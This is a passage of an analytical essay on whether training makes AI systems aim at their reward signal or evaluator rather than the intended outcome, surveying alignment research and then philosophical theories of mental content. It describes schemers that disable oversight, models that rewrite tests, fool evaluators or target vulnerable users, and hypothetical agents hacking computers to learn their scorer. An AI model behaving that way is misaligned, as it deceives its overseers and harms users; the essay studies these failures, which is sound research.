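But a record fits the description too, because the word "success" stays in a file and people copy it into backups and reports. Wentworth's theory gives a good reason to expect the AI to have a concept of the diamond, but a much weaker reason to expect it to aim at the diamond instead of the record. Wentworth wants researchers to find a suitable concept inside the trained AI and point the AI's search at it, rather than leave this choice to training.

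The theory is also unfinished. Wentworth says his results show which information matters but little about how a mind would represent it, and that he understands even less about how trained networks represent it. A commenter on his post objects that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI might not find them natural. This objection hardly affects diamonds, but it could affect much of what people would want from a more general AI.

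Another commenter raises a problem for every argument from simplicity in this section. Training changes a network in small local steps and can't compare all possible solutions. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until they are all in place, finding it might take around e^(1000c) steps, where c is a constant. If training can build the solution from useful pieces of at most 50 parts, it might take around e^(50c). The commenter hasn't worked this out properly, but it suggests that how hard a goal is to learn depends on what the network learned earlier. A label goal might be almost unreachable for a network that has learned nothing about its evaluators, but only a small step away for one that already models them well.

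### Whether the learner aims at a signal at all

So far the label goal has been a candidate only because it fits the labels. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) questions whether fitting the reward makes a goal likely. He considers an agent that can choose between pizza without reward and reward without pizza. He calls it a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses the reward over the pizza, whether or not it represents reward internally. Many people expect very capable agents to be reward optimizers, but Turner strongly disagrees.

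His argument is about what reward does in training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, the weights θ change after each action by

Δθ = α G ∇ log π(a|s),

where α is the step size, G is the total reward that followed the action, with later rewards discounted, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. If locking the door leads to a large reward, the agent becomes more likely to lock the door in similar situations. The reward determines how far the weights move, but the agent never has to observe it or have any concept of it.

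An AI trained like this might acquire a collection of habits, such as locking doors and watching the roof, that together guard the diamond. If it never tampered with anything in training, no update rewarded tampering. An outsider could still describe its behaviour as "make the inspector record a diamond", and that description would fit every label, but nothing in the AI would need to correspond to it.

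This is a strong objection to the claim that training *will* produce the label goal, but it doesn't show that training will produce the outcome goal. A collection of habits isn't a goal of producing the outcome either. For example, an AI that locks doors out of habit may do something useless when a thief comes through the floor.

The objection also doesn't cover every kind of AI. Turner added a note in 2023 saying that his essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO, which adjust behaviour directly without planning against a learned model. The AI in the original vault plans with a learned model, and its designers built it to pursue a predicted label. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

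### What selection keeps

Even if no learner starts out aiming at reward, training may keep whichever learners behave as if they did. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris have developed this idea as the behavioral selection model, which Mallen restates in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026). He asks which patterns of thought lead to actions in training that do most to preserve those same patterns in the finished AI. He gives three main answers:

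| Kind of AI | What it is after | Why it does well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence once people are using it, for its own sake | It aims at what selection depends on |
| Schemer | Almost any long-term goal | It needs to survive training to pursue that goal later |
| Kludge | Many narrow aims, such as hard-coding the answers to tests or flattering users | Training happened to reward each of them |

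An AI whose goal is the label is a fitness-seeker, and one with Turner's collection of habits is close to a kludge. Fitness-seekers, kludges and schemers all behave in much the same way in training, and they all cheat when cheating is rewarded. They could behave very differently after training. A schemer might disable oversight when it gets the chance, while a kludge probably wouldn't carry out a plan unlike anything it had done before. So an AI rewriting its tests to pass them isn't, on its own, good evidence that it wants reward.

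The outcome goal is missing from the table because it does worse whenever the AI can exploit a mistake in the labels. An AI that only wanted the diamond would refuse to fool the inspector and would lose the reward that fooling the inspector would earn. If there were no such mistakes it could exploit, it would do as well as the others, and training would not select against it.

When several motivations do equally well in training, something else must determine which one the model learns, as with the two reporters. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) offers a reason to expect fitness-seekers. A single goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations than a narrow habit does. A schemer also has a single goal, but it needs the extra reasoning step that reward is only a means to that goal. That step never changes what the schemer does in training, so it might disappear and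 leave a fitness-seeker.

The simplicity argument that began with the diamond reverses when developers train a general model on thousands of tasks, because each task has a different outcome, such as working code, a correct diagnosis or a safe diamond. "Get the reward" covers all of them with one pointer. But "do what the developers intended" covers them all too, so the breadth of training doesn't clearly favour the label. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also says fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. It mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to exploit its reward during training, so that an instruction-following model can score about as well as a reward-seeking one.

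"The label goal" also covers several goals that training may not distinguish between. A fitness-seeker might want a high reward for the whole episode (all the actions that share one reward), or only care about the reward that follows its current action. These goals are equivalent if the reward comes once at the end. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders judges that AIs that seek reward within the episode are the most likely, because reinforcement learning favours them. But he adds that a model's earlier training might favour AIs with longer-term aims.

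These differences affect what happens when developers try to remove the label goal. They could honestly offer an AI control of its own reward inside an isolated container, and an AI that cared only about reward would accept. If the developers then trained against accepting, the next AI might have learned not to believe the offer, or it might want influence more than reward and refuse so that it stays in use. Redwood Research thinks repeated selection of this kind risks producing goals that are harder to find, although its examples are idealised and real motivations would probably be mixed.

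Mallen says his model leaves out how an AI might change its aims by reflecting on them, which he thinks could be the main cause of its motivations. The model also doesn't determine which of several equally successful motivations training will produce. Measurements of real systems could help answer that question, and one early result suggests that training favours the label. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that successive versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers.

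## Experiments on learners trained with better evaluators

Researchers can test some predictions about what training favours by using a task whose correct answers they know. They hide those answers from the learner, train it with an evaluator who makes mistakes, and then compare its answers with the correct ones. Some of these experiments test whether learners copy the evaluator's errors or do better than the evaluator. Others test what happens when the evaluator improves, which is closer to hiring another inspector.

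### Strong students with weak supervisors

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models to supervise large ones. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new cases, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. They then calculated how much of the gap the student had closed:

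share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one of their side experiments, an old image classifier was right 56.6% of the time. A stronger vision model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on the old classifier's labels. A model that only copied the old classifier would have stayed at 56.6%, so the stronger model recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 42%.

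On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. In chess, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size. Students trained to predict which chatbot replies people prefer usually recovered only about 10%. Some of these results improved with an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

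The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. A student that always gave the correct answer would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right, but Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed noticeably more than that. When the gap between the models was large, students tended to improve at first and then get worse within the first pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap. But finding that moment requires correct answers, and using the supervisor's labels to choose when to stop would have missed 10 of those points.

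Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), a follow-up, found that agreement with the supervisor similarly declined as students got larger under two improved training methods, but stayed level under ordinary training. So it would be risky to assume that making models bigger will solve the problem by itself.

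### Errors that are easy to copy

The small supervisors' mistakes may have been hard for the larger models to predict, so Burns and colleagues also tried supervisors whose mistakes were easier or harder to copy. For some of these tests, they trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations. They made a supervisor fully predictable by restricting it to some of the features available to the student.

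| Mistakes in the labels | Result |
|---|---|
| Random | The student did much better than its labels |
| Fully predictable by the student | The student did little better than the supervisor |
| Fully predictable, with random mistakes added | The student did about as well as the supervisor had before the random mistakes |
| The supervisor's verdict appears in the question | The student recovered almost none of the gap |

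In the third row, training removed the random mistakes and left the predictable ones, as one would expect from the formula for the label goal's advantage, I(L;X|O).

For the last row, the researchers gave every question an extra sentence that stated the supervisor's opinion and asked for the student's. Average recovery fell from about 20% of the gap to 0.2%. The confidence term didn't help much, since recovery with it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, with a wide margin of error.

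Students could be expected to take this shortcut. Suppose a supervisor is wrong in 30% of cases, equally often for either answer. Reading the verdict from the question then saves about 0.88 bits per case compared with knowing only the truth, so a 500-bit advantage for predicting the truth would be gone after about 570 cases. The experiment is an extreme case of a learner already having a good model of its evaluator. Burns and colleagues list such learners as a major reason their main results could be too optimistic, because future models will probably be very good at predicting people.

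Copying also depends on what the student can represent. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for linear learners, whose predictions are a linear function of the labels they receive. In one example, each case consists of three coin tosses, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor labels each case 2u + z + v, but the student can only use u and z, so it learns 2u + z.

| True value | Supervisor's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
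|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student ignores v in both rows. It loses information in the first, where the supervisor was right about v, and benefits in the second, where the supervisor was wrong. The cases, labels and student are identical in both rows, so nobody can tell from them whether the student is better than its supervisor.

Li and Cai show that a limited number of clean labels is enough to decide how much weight to give each of m supervisors, because the designers have to estimate at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however complicated the student is. The clean labels may contain random errors, provided they are right on average. But they must not share the supervisors' systematic mistakes, so somebody still has to supply labels that are free of those mistakes.

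### A model that answers differently for Bob

Burns and colleagues trained student models on labels that contained mistakes, so the goal of matching the labels fit the training data better than the goal of answering correctly. A test of the regress argument should also cover the harder case, in which all the training labels are correct and the two goals fit equally well.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In an addition task, for example, the models learned to call a sum correct when the prompt contained Bob and the sum's first digit was one too high.

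The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the answers the model gave Alice. A probe could fit those labels equally well by detecting the correct answer or by detecting whatever the model was about to output. These two rules give different results on Bob's prompts.

Most probes that read the middle layers followed the correct answer. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The best method closed 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful contexts. It still closed 75% when the probes learned only from Alice's easiest questions and were tested on Bob's hardest. So training can favour the truth over a rule that fits just as well, which counts against the bolder version of premise 4.

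However, the probes may have been following one way of labelling more than the truth itself, because probes trained on Bob's wrong labels didn't switch to matching the model's output in Alice's prompts either. Probes in later layers also generalised less predictably. And Mallen and colleagues had trained the models on the correct answers, so they knew there was something true for the probes to find. A developer couldn't be as sure of that with a model whose knowledge goes beyond people's.

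### Why the tampering has no labels

In the experiments by Roger and colleagues, including the one with the vault made of short programs, the overseers could label only the trusted cases. These cases were simple enough to understand and contained no tampering.

Roger and colleagues included no correctly labelled examples of successful tampering in the trusted cases, and one could object that this made the problem artificially hard. They explain that the labels would have to come from another measurement, such as a person's judgement of the data, and that they wanted methods that work "even when this additional measurement can be fooled". They add that people may be unable to construct a convincing fake and still understand it well enough to be sure it is one. So they built premise 1 into the design of the experiment.

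They looked for other ways to distinguish real successes from faked ones. One method relies on failed tampering. If someone doctors one camera and forgets the other, the two disagree, and the owners can see that something went wrong even if they don't know where the diamond is. The researchers trained a probe to recognise a model's activations when its measurements disagree, then used it to flag cases in which every measurement was positive but the activations resembled those from failed tampering.

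On the vault programs, this method and three others clearly beat simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in one place that no method came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but in another that four did. They also tested stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditors instead. The disagreement method worked best on these stories but was far from perfect. Some probes trained only on the trusted stories, which were easy cases with correct labels, learned to rank the fakes above the real successes.

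None of the methods beat the baselines at finding incorrect functions that passed their tests. A buggy function often passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement among test results is not a sign of tampering. The researchers also did not train any AI to avoid detection. An AI that learned to leave no failed attempts behind would remove the evidence that their most promising method needs.

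### Stress tests in 2026

These studies from 2023 used models that are now old, and they left open how well such methods would work on less convenient data. Researchers from the MATS training programme and Anthropic tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). They studied methods that train a model on easy questions in the hope that it will answer hard ones truthfully, and unsupervised methods, which use no labels. One unsupervised method looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its negation get confident, opposite scores, as they should when one is true and the other false.

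But many other properties separate a statement from its negation. The researchers took maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a sentence in which a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than two. The researchers suspect that a character's opinion is more noticeable to the model.

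In another test, the prompt asked the models whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method gave labels that matched the speaker's politics better than they matched the facts. When the prompt asked for the speaker's politics instead, the same methods identified them. Combining many probes helped only sometimes.

When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe computer commands, almost no method scored above 0.75 AUROC at separating safe commands from malicious ones. The exception was a probe trained on easy comparisons of numbers, which reached 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion. The methods were also overconfident about questions with no factual answer. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, reports that one method classified all politically liberal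 answers as correct.

Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, such as those of Burns and colleagues, and some of their datasets are artificial. Still, their results make the success with Alice and Bob look less general. The methods tended to find whatever was most noticeable in the data, which was sometimes the truth. The researchers also warn that nobody would have the correct answers in real use, so a method could fail unnoticed until the consequences were severe.

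### Training against a check that can be fooled

In all the experiments above, the learner's outputs did not affect what the evaluator saw next. Reinforcement learning changes this, because it rewards whatever outputs score well and so can move a model towards cases the evaluator gets wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares how often people approved of language models' answers with how often the answers were correct, before and after training with a reward meant to reflect human preferences. Approval rose by 14.3% for programming and by 6.0% or 9.4% for question answering, depending on the reward, but correctness hardly changed. People also became worse at judging the answers and accepted more wrong ones.

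The researchers then trained models with a better reward, without the flaws of the ordinary one. Those models misled people far less often, and their answers became more correct. The better evaluator therefore helped, at least for one step of the regress. The theorem prover's cheating also largely went away after its developers wrote a stricter check. Neither group tested how much harder they would have to train the models before the better check failed too.

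*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) comes closest to measuring this. Its researchers trained language models to score well with a reward model, a network that imitates human preferences, and tracked their scores from a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for what people really want. Both scores rose at first. With more training, the ordinary score kept rising while the gold score began to fall. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gain in gold score followed

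R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. The constants α and β change smoothly with the size of the reward model, and a larger one can withstand more training before the gold score falls.

The derivative of R is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd*. The whole gain has disappeared by the time d is e times as large, which means that the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Here is how the peak moves for some invented values of α, with β fixed at 1:

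| α | KL divergence at the peak | Gain in gold score at the peak | KL divergence when the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | 7.4 | 403 |
| 4 | 403 | 20.1 | 2,981 |
| 5 | 2,981 | 54.6 | 22,026 |

A modest improvement in the evaluator can therefore allow far more training and a much better result. But as long as β is greater than zero, the formula has a peak. This looks like a quantitative version of the regress, in which each better check fails later than the last. The formula is only a curve that fits the experiments, though, and it could be wrong about amounts of training that nobody tried.

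The researchers also varied the size of the trained model. Larger models reached their best gold score at about the same KL divergence as smaller ones, so they did not seem to exploit the reward sooner, and the gap between their proxy and gold scores was very similar. This is mild evidence against the idea that premise 3 becomes more important as models become more capable, although the experiment covered a limited range of sizes and the models only wrote text.

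*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model. The researchers tried to correct for one known flaw, a tendency to favour long answers. Like the audits of the vault, the correction removed one wrong target and left others. It changed the balance between quality and KL divergence, but it didn't relieve the overall problem and may have made it worse.

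*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the peak depends on the number of human comparisons used to build the reward, and how far designers should train for a given number. This approach treats a flawed evaluator as safe to train against up to a limit, and designers who knew that limit could stop in time. But finding the limit seems to require either a better measurement or a theory of how the evaluator goes wrong.

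### When the stronger check doesn't help

Averages like these can hide a learner that treats some evaluators differently from others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An auditor would need to read about 150 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one vulnerable user, and would then have to recognise the manipulation.

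Williams and Carroll found that measures such as using an AI judge to filter out bad outputs during training helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models' manipulation sometimes became subtler. This supports premise 3, because models trained this way could still reach behaviour that both the judge and the users accepted. However, the users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would be fooled.

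A new check also has to be better than the old one before it can correct anything. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who evaluated GPT-4's answers knowing that it was usually but not always right. In one study, with 192 participants, half read arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In another, participants searched online to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

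Recchia and colleagues didn't train a learner on these judgements. But if online research mainly makes evaluators more confident in what the model told them, adding it to a set of measurements would produce labels with the same mistakes, stated more confidently, even though it might look like an obvious improvement.

### What a single incident could reveal

A single incident outside a planned experiment would be harder to interpret. An example would be AI agents breaking into another company's computers during a test of their hacking skills, apparently mainly to find out how their scorer worked.

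This would look very much like a label goal, but a schemer or a kludge could behave the same way. So could an agent that wanted to do what its testers intended but found the instructions unclear. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test the agents in situations where the scorer's verdict conflicts with each of the other aims.

Seeing hundreds of agents break in wouldn't help much if they could exchange messages, because one agent's idea could have spread to the rest. Such a break-in would be much better evidence for premise 3, since it would mean the agents could reach systems nobody had meant them to touch.

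### What the experimenters used as the truth

Every experimenter needed a comparison to tell whether the learner had gone wrong. The table lists the comparisons they used and the premise that each result mainly bears on.

| Study | What counted as the truth | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Benchmark answers, best chess moves and human preferences | 2, because predictable errors favoured copying |
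| Mallen and colleagues | Known correct answers | 4, and against its bolder version |
| Roger and colleagues | The program's actual state for the vault, and GPT-4's answers for the stories | 1, which they assumed, and 4 |
| Canavan and colleagues | Labels from existing datasets | 4, because noticeable features often beat the truth |
| *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* | Whether answers were correct | 3 |
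| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | A separate reward model | 3 |
| Williams and Carroll | Their knowledge of which simulated users were vulnerable | 3 |

Some of these standards, such as GPT-4's answers about the stories, are measurements that could be wrong. This does little harm in the experiments, because the learners never trained on the standard, so training did not push them to target it. If the researchers had used it to supply the training labels, they would have needed another standard to check the results.

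None of the experiments follows the regress for many steps. Burns and colleagues ran the longest series while trying to improve their chess models. A small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, until three rounds of training had reached the largest. In chess, this worked better than having the small model label puzzles directly for the largest, but the same method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all with human preferences. The series also didn't introduce a new evaluator to correct a learner that had fooled the previous one.

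To test this directly, researchers could train a model until it fooled its evaluator, add a better evaluator, and repeat this for several rounds. They could then see whether each new evaluator took longer to fool and whether the model did less harm after fooling it. They would still have to extrapolate from those rounds to the next one.

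## The same problem in theories of mental content

Philosophers of mind have long argued about a puzzle much like the one in the vault. Whenever a toad sees a worm, there is also a worm-shaped pattern of light on its retina. The worm is the distal (farther) cause of the toad's brain state, and the pattern is a proximal (nearer) one. Most people would say that the toad sees the worm, so a theory of perception has to explain why the brain state is about the worm rather than the pattern. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

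What the toad's brain state means determines when the toad is mistaken. Toads' brains also respond to strips of cardboard that move like worms. When a toad sees the cardboard, its brain state is false if it means "there's a worm", but true if it means "there's a worm-shaped pattern on my retina". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* makes the general point that whether a belief or perception is true depends partly on its content.

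Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, begins with a crude theory on which a state is about whatever reliably causes it. Nobody accepts this theory, and it can't solve the distality problem, because the worm and the retinal pattern both reliably cause the toad's state. Karen Neander proposed a more careful theory, on which a perception is about whatever the mechanism that produces it evolved to respond to. But the toad's ancestors responded to worms by responding to retinal patterns, and Neander accepts that evolution selected the mechanism for doing both. The toad's evolutionary history is therefore consistent with either content, just as the vault's first training set was consistent with either goal.

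### Dretske's reply to the list of stimuli

Fred Dretske's paper "Misrepresentation" (1986) discusses bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, they swim towards magnetic north, which takes them away from oxygen-rich surface water and towards the oxygen-free water they need. A bar magnet can send them the wrong way. As Feser (2010) explains in a summary of the paper, the bacterium's inner state may seem to mean "oxygen-free water this way", since the mechanism's function is to find such water. On that reading, the bar magnet would make the state false.

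Dretske did not think this was enough, because the state could equally mean "the magnetic field points this way", which is true even beside a bar magnet. He saw "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation" in an organism with only one way of detecting something.

He thought an organism with two ways could do better. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that can recognise a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, either of which is enough to produce a certain brain state, R. It would be arbitrary to say that R is about the sight, because the sound produces it just as well, and the same goes for the sound. The snake is involved both times, so R seems to be about the snake. (The two routes must not share some nearer cause, as the vault's sensors did when they were all reading the same fake display.)

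But R could also mean "a snake-like sight or a snake-like sound". The vault's owners would have the same difficulty with a system that aimed to make either the camera or the inspector report a diamond.

Dretske replied that some animals can learn new signs. If the rat often notices a particular smell when it meets a rattlesnake, that smell may start to produce R as well. "Sight or sound" then no longer covers everything that produces R, and any longer list will be out of date once the rat learns another sign. Dretske argued that if R has meant the same thing throughout, it must have meant the snake.

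That doesn't follow, because a description can stay the same while the things that fit it change:

| What R might mean | Before the rat learns the smell | After it learns the smell | When someone plays a recording of a rattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A snake-like sight or sound" | fits | leaves out the smell | R is true |
| "A snake-like sight, sound or smell" | includes too much | fits | R is true |
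| "A stimulus I associate with this state" | fits | fits | R is true |
| "A snake" | fits | fits | R is false |

If the list of stimuli is open-ended, the state's content can't be any fixed list of them, but it could still be "a stimulus I associate with this state". That content still applies when new signs are added, for the same reason that "whatever ends up as the label" still applied with new inspectors.

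Garson defends a slightly different version of Dretske's reply. He argues that R never means a fixed list, even for one rat at one moment, because a state's content should match the function of the mechanism that produces it. No mechanism in the species has the function of responding to a particular list. The mechanism that produces R has the function of responding to "whatever sensory stimuli the association mechanism happens to recruit". This rules out the lists, but taken literally it describes stimuli and doesn't mention snakes.

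A defender of Dretske could object that this description is too empty to be a content. If it covers anything that can produce R, then R is true whenever it occurs, and a state that can't be false arguably doesn't represent anything. But the description could be limited to stimuli that the rat's senses or its learning have linked to R. R would then be false when a random burst of brain activity set it off. It would still be true when the rat heard a recording, though, and Dretske wanted to explain how R could be false in cases like that.

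Considering why R was useful may help more. A rat gains nothing by jumping away from a recording, but it may survive by jumping away from a snake. A theory that bases R's content on what made the jump worthwhile therefore has grounds for choosing the snake. But Neander's theory is "input-oriented", as Schulte (2018) calls it in *Perceiving the World Outside*. It bases content on what the mechanism responds to, and the rat responds to snakes by responding to stimuli. Slater also argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning and unchanging meaning fails to establish the kind of misrepresentation Dretske wanted.

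### Seeing the same thing in different light

Neander tried to solve the problem by appealing to the direction of information flow. On her account, a retinal pattern carries information about the worm, but the worm doesn't carry information about the pattern. When a perception has several possible contents, she chooses the one farthest back in that flow.

Schulte objects that Neander's rule can go too far back in the chain of causes. He imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium. The insect's colour carries information about its potassium, so the rule implies that the toad sees the insect as rich in potassium. But Neander wanted perceptions to represent visible properties such as colour and shape, and the toad can't see potassium.

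Schulte's own solution uses perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of a property while the stimulus changes. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes Schulte's example of an object 1 cm high. Its image on the toad's retina covers 2° when the object is about 29 cm away and 32° when it is less than 2 cm away. The same brain cells respond in both cases. An object of the right kind was present every time this response helped the toad's ancestors catch something, while the retinal pattern varied. Schulte concludes that the response is about the object.

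The list "a 2° image or a 32° image or..." would also fit, so Schulte adds that a perception represents its most natural cause, meaning the one whose description is least like a list. When two causes are equally natural, it represents the nearer one. The toad's perception therefore represents something red rather than something rich in potassium.

Garson objects that Schulte's naturalness rule is ad hoc, added only to get the right answer. He prefers Dretske's reply, which relies on the fact that some animals learn. But learning doesn't rule out the content "a stimulus I associate with this state", so Dretske's reply probably needs a rule like Schulte's too.

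Balthazar makes a more serious objection. The eye receives only light, and a visual system can achieve colour constancy by detecting some feature of that light that stays the same when the illumination changes. That feature is present whenever the surface's colour is, so the perception might be about the feature instead of the surface.

He illustrates this with an animal looking at two surfaces, a white one that reflects all the light falling on it and a grey one that reflects half. The animal's visual system assumes that the lighting is even and that the brightest patch is white.

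| Illumination of the white and grey surfaces | Light reaching the eye from each | What looks white |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | the white surface |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | the white surface |
| 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | the grey surface |

In the first two rows, the amount of light from the white surface changes, but that surface is always the source of the brightest patch, so the visual state could mean either "that surface is white" or "that patch is the brightest". Only one of these is true in the third row, where the animal is seeing correctly if the state is about the patch but is under an illusion if it is about the surface.

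Schulte's naturalness rule doesn't clearly favour the surface, because "the brightest patch" is a relation between patches rather than a list, and Balthazar argues that the surface's colour also depends on relations. For example, an electron in the surface can absorb light with an energy of 2 electronvolts only if there is a free energy level exactly that far above its own. Choosing the nearer cause wouldn't help either, because that is the light.

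Balthazar admits that the brightness rule is a toy example. A real visual system uses much more complicated features of the light. This might help Schulte, since a complicated feature looks less natural than a white surface, but Balthazar replies that the physics of real surfaces is complicated too. Whoever is right about naturalness, constancy alone doesn't settle what the animal represents. An animal has access to the world only through its senses, so some feature of the stimulus, however complicated, will always fit its responses as well as the object does.

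Balthazar also points out that an animal may be able to cope with changing light even if its ancestors never needed to. If the light in their environment never changed, one particular pattern of light was present every time the mechanism helped them, and Schulte's argument doesn't apply. For the same reason, a learner's ability to tell the diamond from the camera image doesn't guarantee that training used that ability.

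Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that recent theories based only on information get the distance wrong, just as evolutionary theories do.

### Putnam's reinterpretations

Philosophers add constancy and naturalness as constraints because the existing ones leave too many contents possible. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Hilary Putnam argued that adding such constraints could never fix what words refer to. Lewis (1984) reconstructs his argument and replies to it in *Putnam's Paradox*.

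Putnam's argument, as Lewis presents it, starts from the idea that our words refer to whatever would make our whole theory of the world true. Suppose the whole theory is that the diamond is in the vault and the copy isn't, but a thief has swapped the diamond for the copy, which is made of glass. The theory is still true if "the diamond" refers to the piece of glass and "the copy" refers to the diamond.

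The owners might add that the diamond is harder than the copy. This is true on the new interpretation if "is harder than" refers to the relation of being softer. More generally, if a theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, some way of assigning things to its words makes all its sentences true. A theory of everything could then hardly be false, which Lewis finds incredible.

Putnam would treat any constraint on reference that the owners describe as "just more theory". Suppose they say that "the diamond" has to refer to whatever caused people to start using the phrase. This adds a sentence to the theory, but "caused" and "refer" are words too, and some interpretation will make the new sentence true along with the old ones.

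Lewis answers that Putnam has confused a constraint with a description of it. If there is a causal constraint on reference, an interpretation has to respect the actual causes, not just make a sentence containing the word "caused" come true. Lewis calls the constraint C and its description C-theory, and writes that C is "not to be imposed just by accepting C-theory". An interpretation on which "the diamond" refers to the glass might violate C even if nobody had ever stated it.

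Lewis explains why this answer can seem unconvincing. Whenever someone describes a constraint, a sceptic can ask what fixes the reference of the words in the description. The sceptic can ask the same question about any further description, and so can't lose. The breaker in the vault game had a similar advantage. But Lewis points out that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another." The description may still be correct, and its words may refer to the right things because of the very constraint they describe.

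A better reason to suspect that every constraint is just more theory starts from the assumption that people's decisions settle what their words refer to. Any such decision would itself be something people said or thought, so it would need interpreting too. Lewis therefore denies that reference depends only on people's decisions.

Lewis favours a constraint that comes from the things words refer to. Most collections of things are miscellaneous, like the coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Others, such as all the silver things, share something in nature, which makes them more eligible for a word to refer to. For Lewis, a thing is more eligible when it takes a shorter chain of definitions to reach it from the basic properties of physics. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that he balances eligibility against how well an interpretation fits the data. Williams (2007)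 considers this the best response available to philosophers who think that words get their meaning from the interpretation that best fits how people use them.

Putnam called the idea of such favoured classes "spooky". It does require some ways of classifying things to be more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks. Lewis replies that physicists already assume this when they claim to discover fundamental properties such as mass and charge.

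### Labels as sentences

The dispute corresponds closely to the regress argument:

| Reference | Training |
|---|---|
| Sentences in a theory | Labelled cases |
| An interpretation that makes every sentence true | A goal that fits every label |
| Another sentence, describing a constraint | Another label, from a better check |
| A constraint that holds whether or not anyone states it | Inductive bias |
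| Eligibility, balanced against fit | Simplicity, balanced against fit |

Even an instruction that seems to state the constraint can be reinterpreted. The owners might write "aim at the diamond, not at the record" in the system's instructions and reward it for obeying. But they would still have to label some behaviour as obedient, and the system could learn to do whatever gets recorded as obedience.

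If training has an inductive bias toward systems that aim at the diamond, it will tend to produce them whether or not any label describes the bias or the system represents it. Showing that labels can't determine the goal therefore wouldn't show that nothing else can.

Lewis has an advantage over the vault's owners, though. He is sure that our words refer to particular things, so he can infer that some constraint makes them do so, even if nobody has found it. The owners can't argue this way, because they are still trying to find out whether their system aims at the diamond.

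His constraint also works best against bizarre interpretations, such as one on which "cat" refers to a random collection of sparrows and shoes. But Lewis admits that some close rivals remain. W. V. Quine suggested that a word for rabbits might refer to brief stages of rabbits, and Lewis thinks these stages are only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. So eligibility may do no more than natural abstractions did to favour the diamond over the inspector's record.

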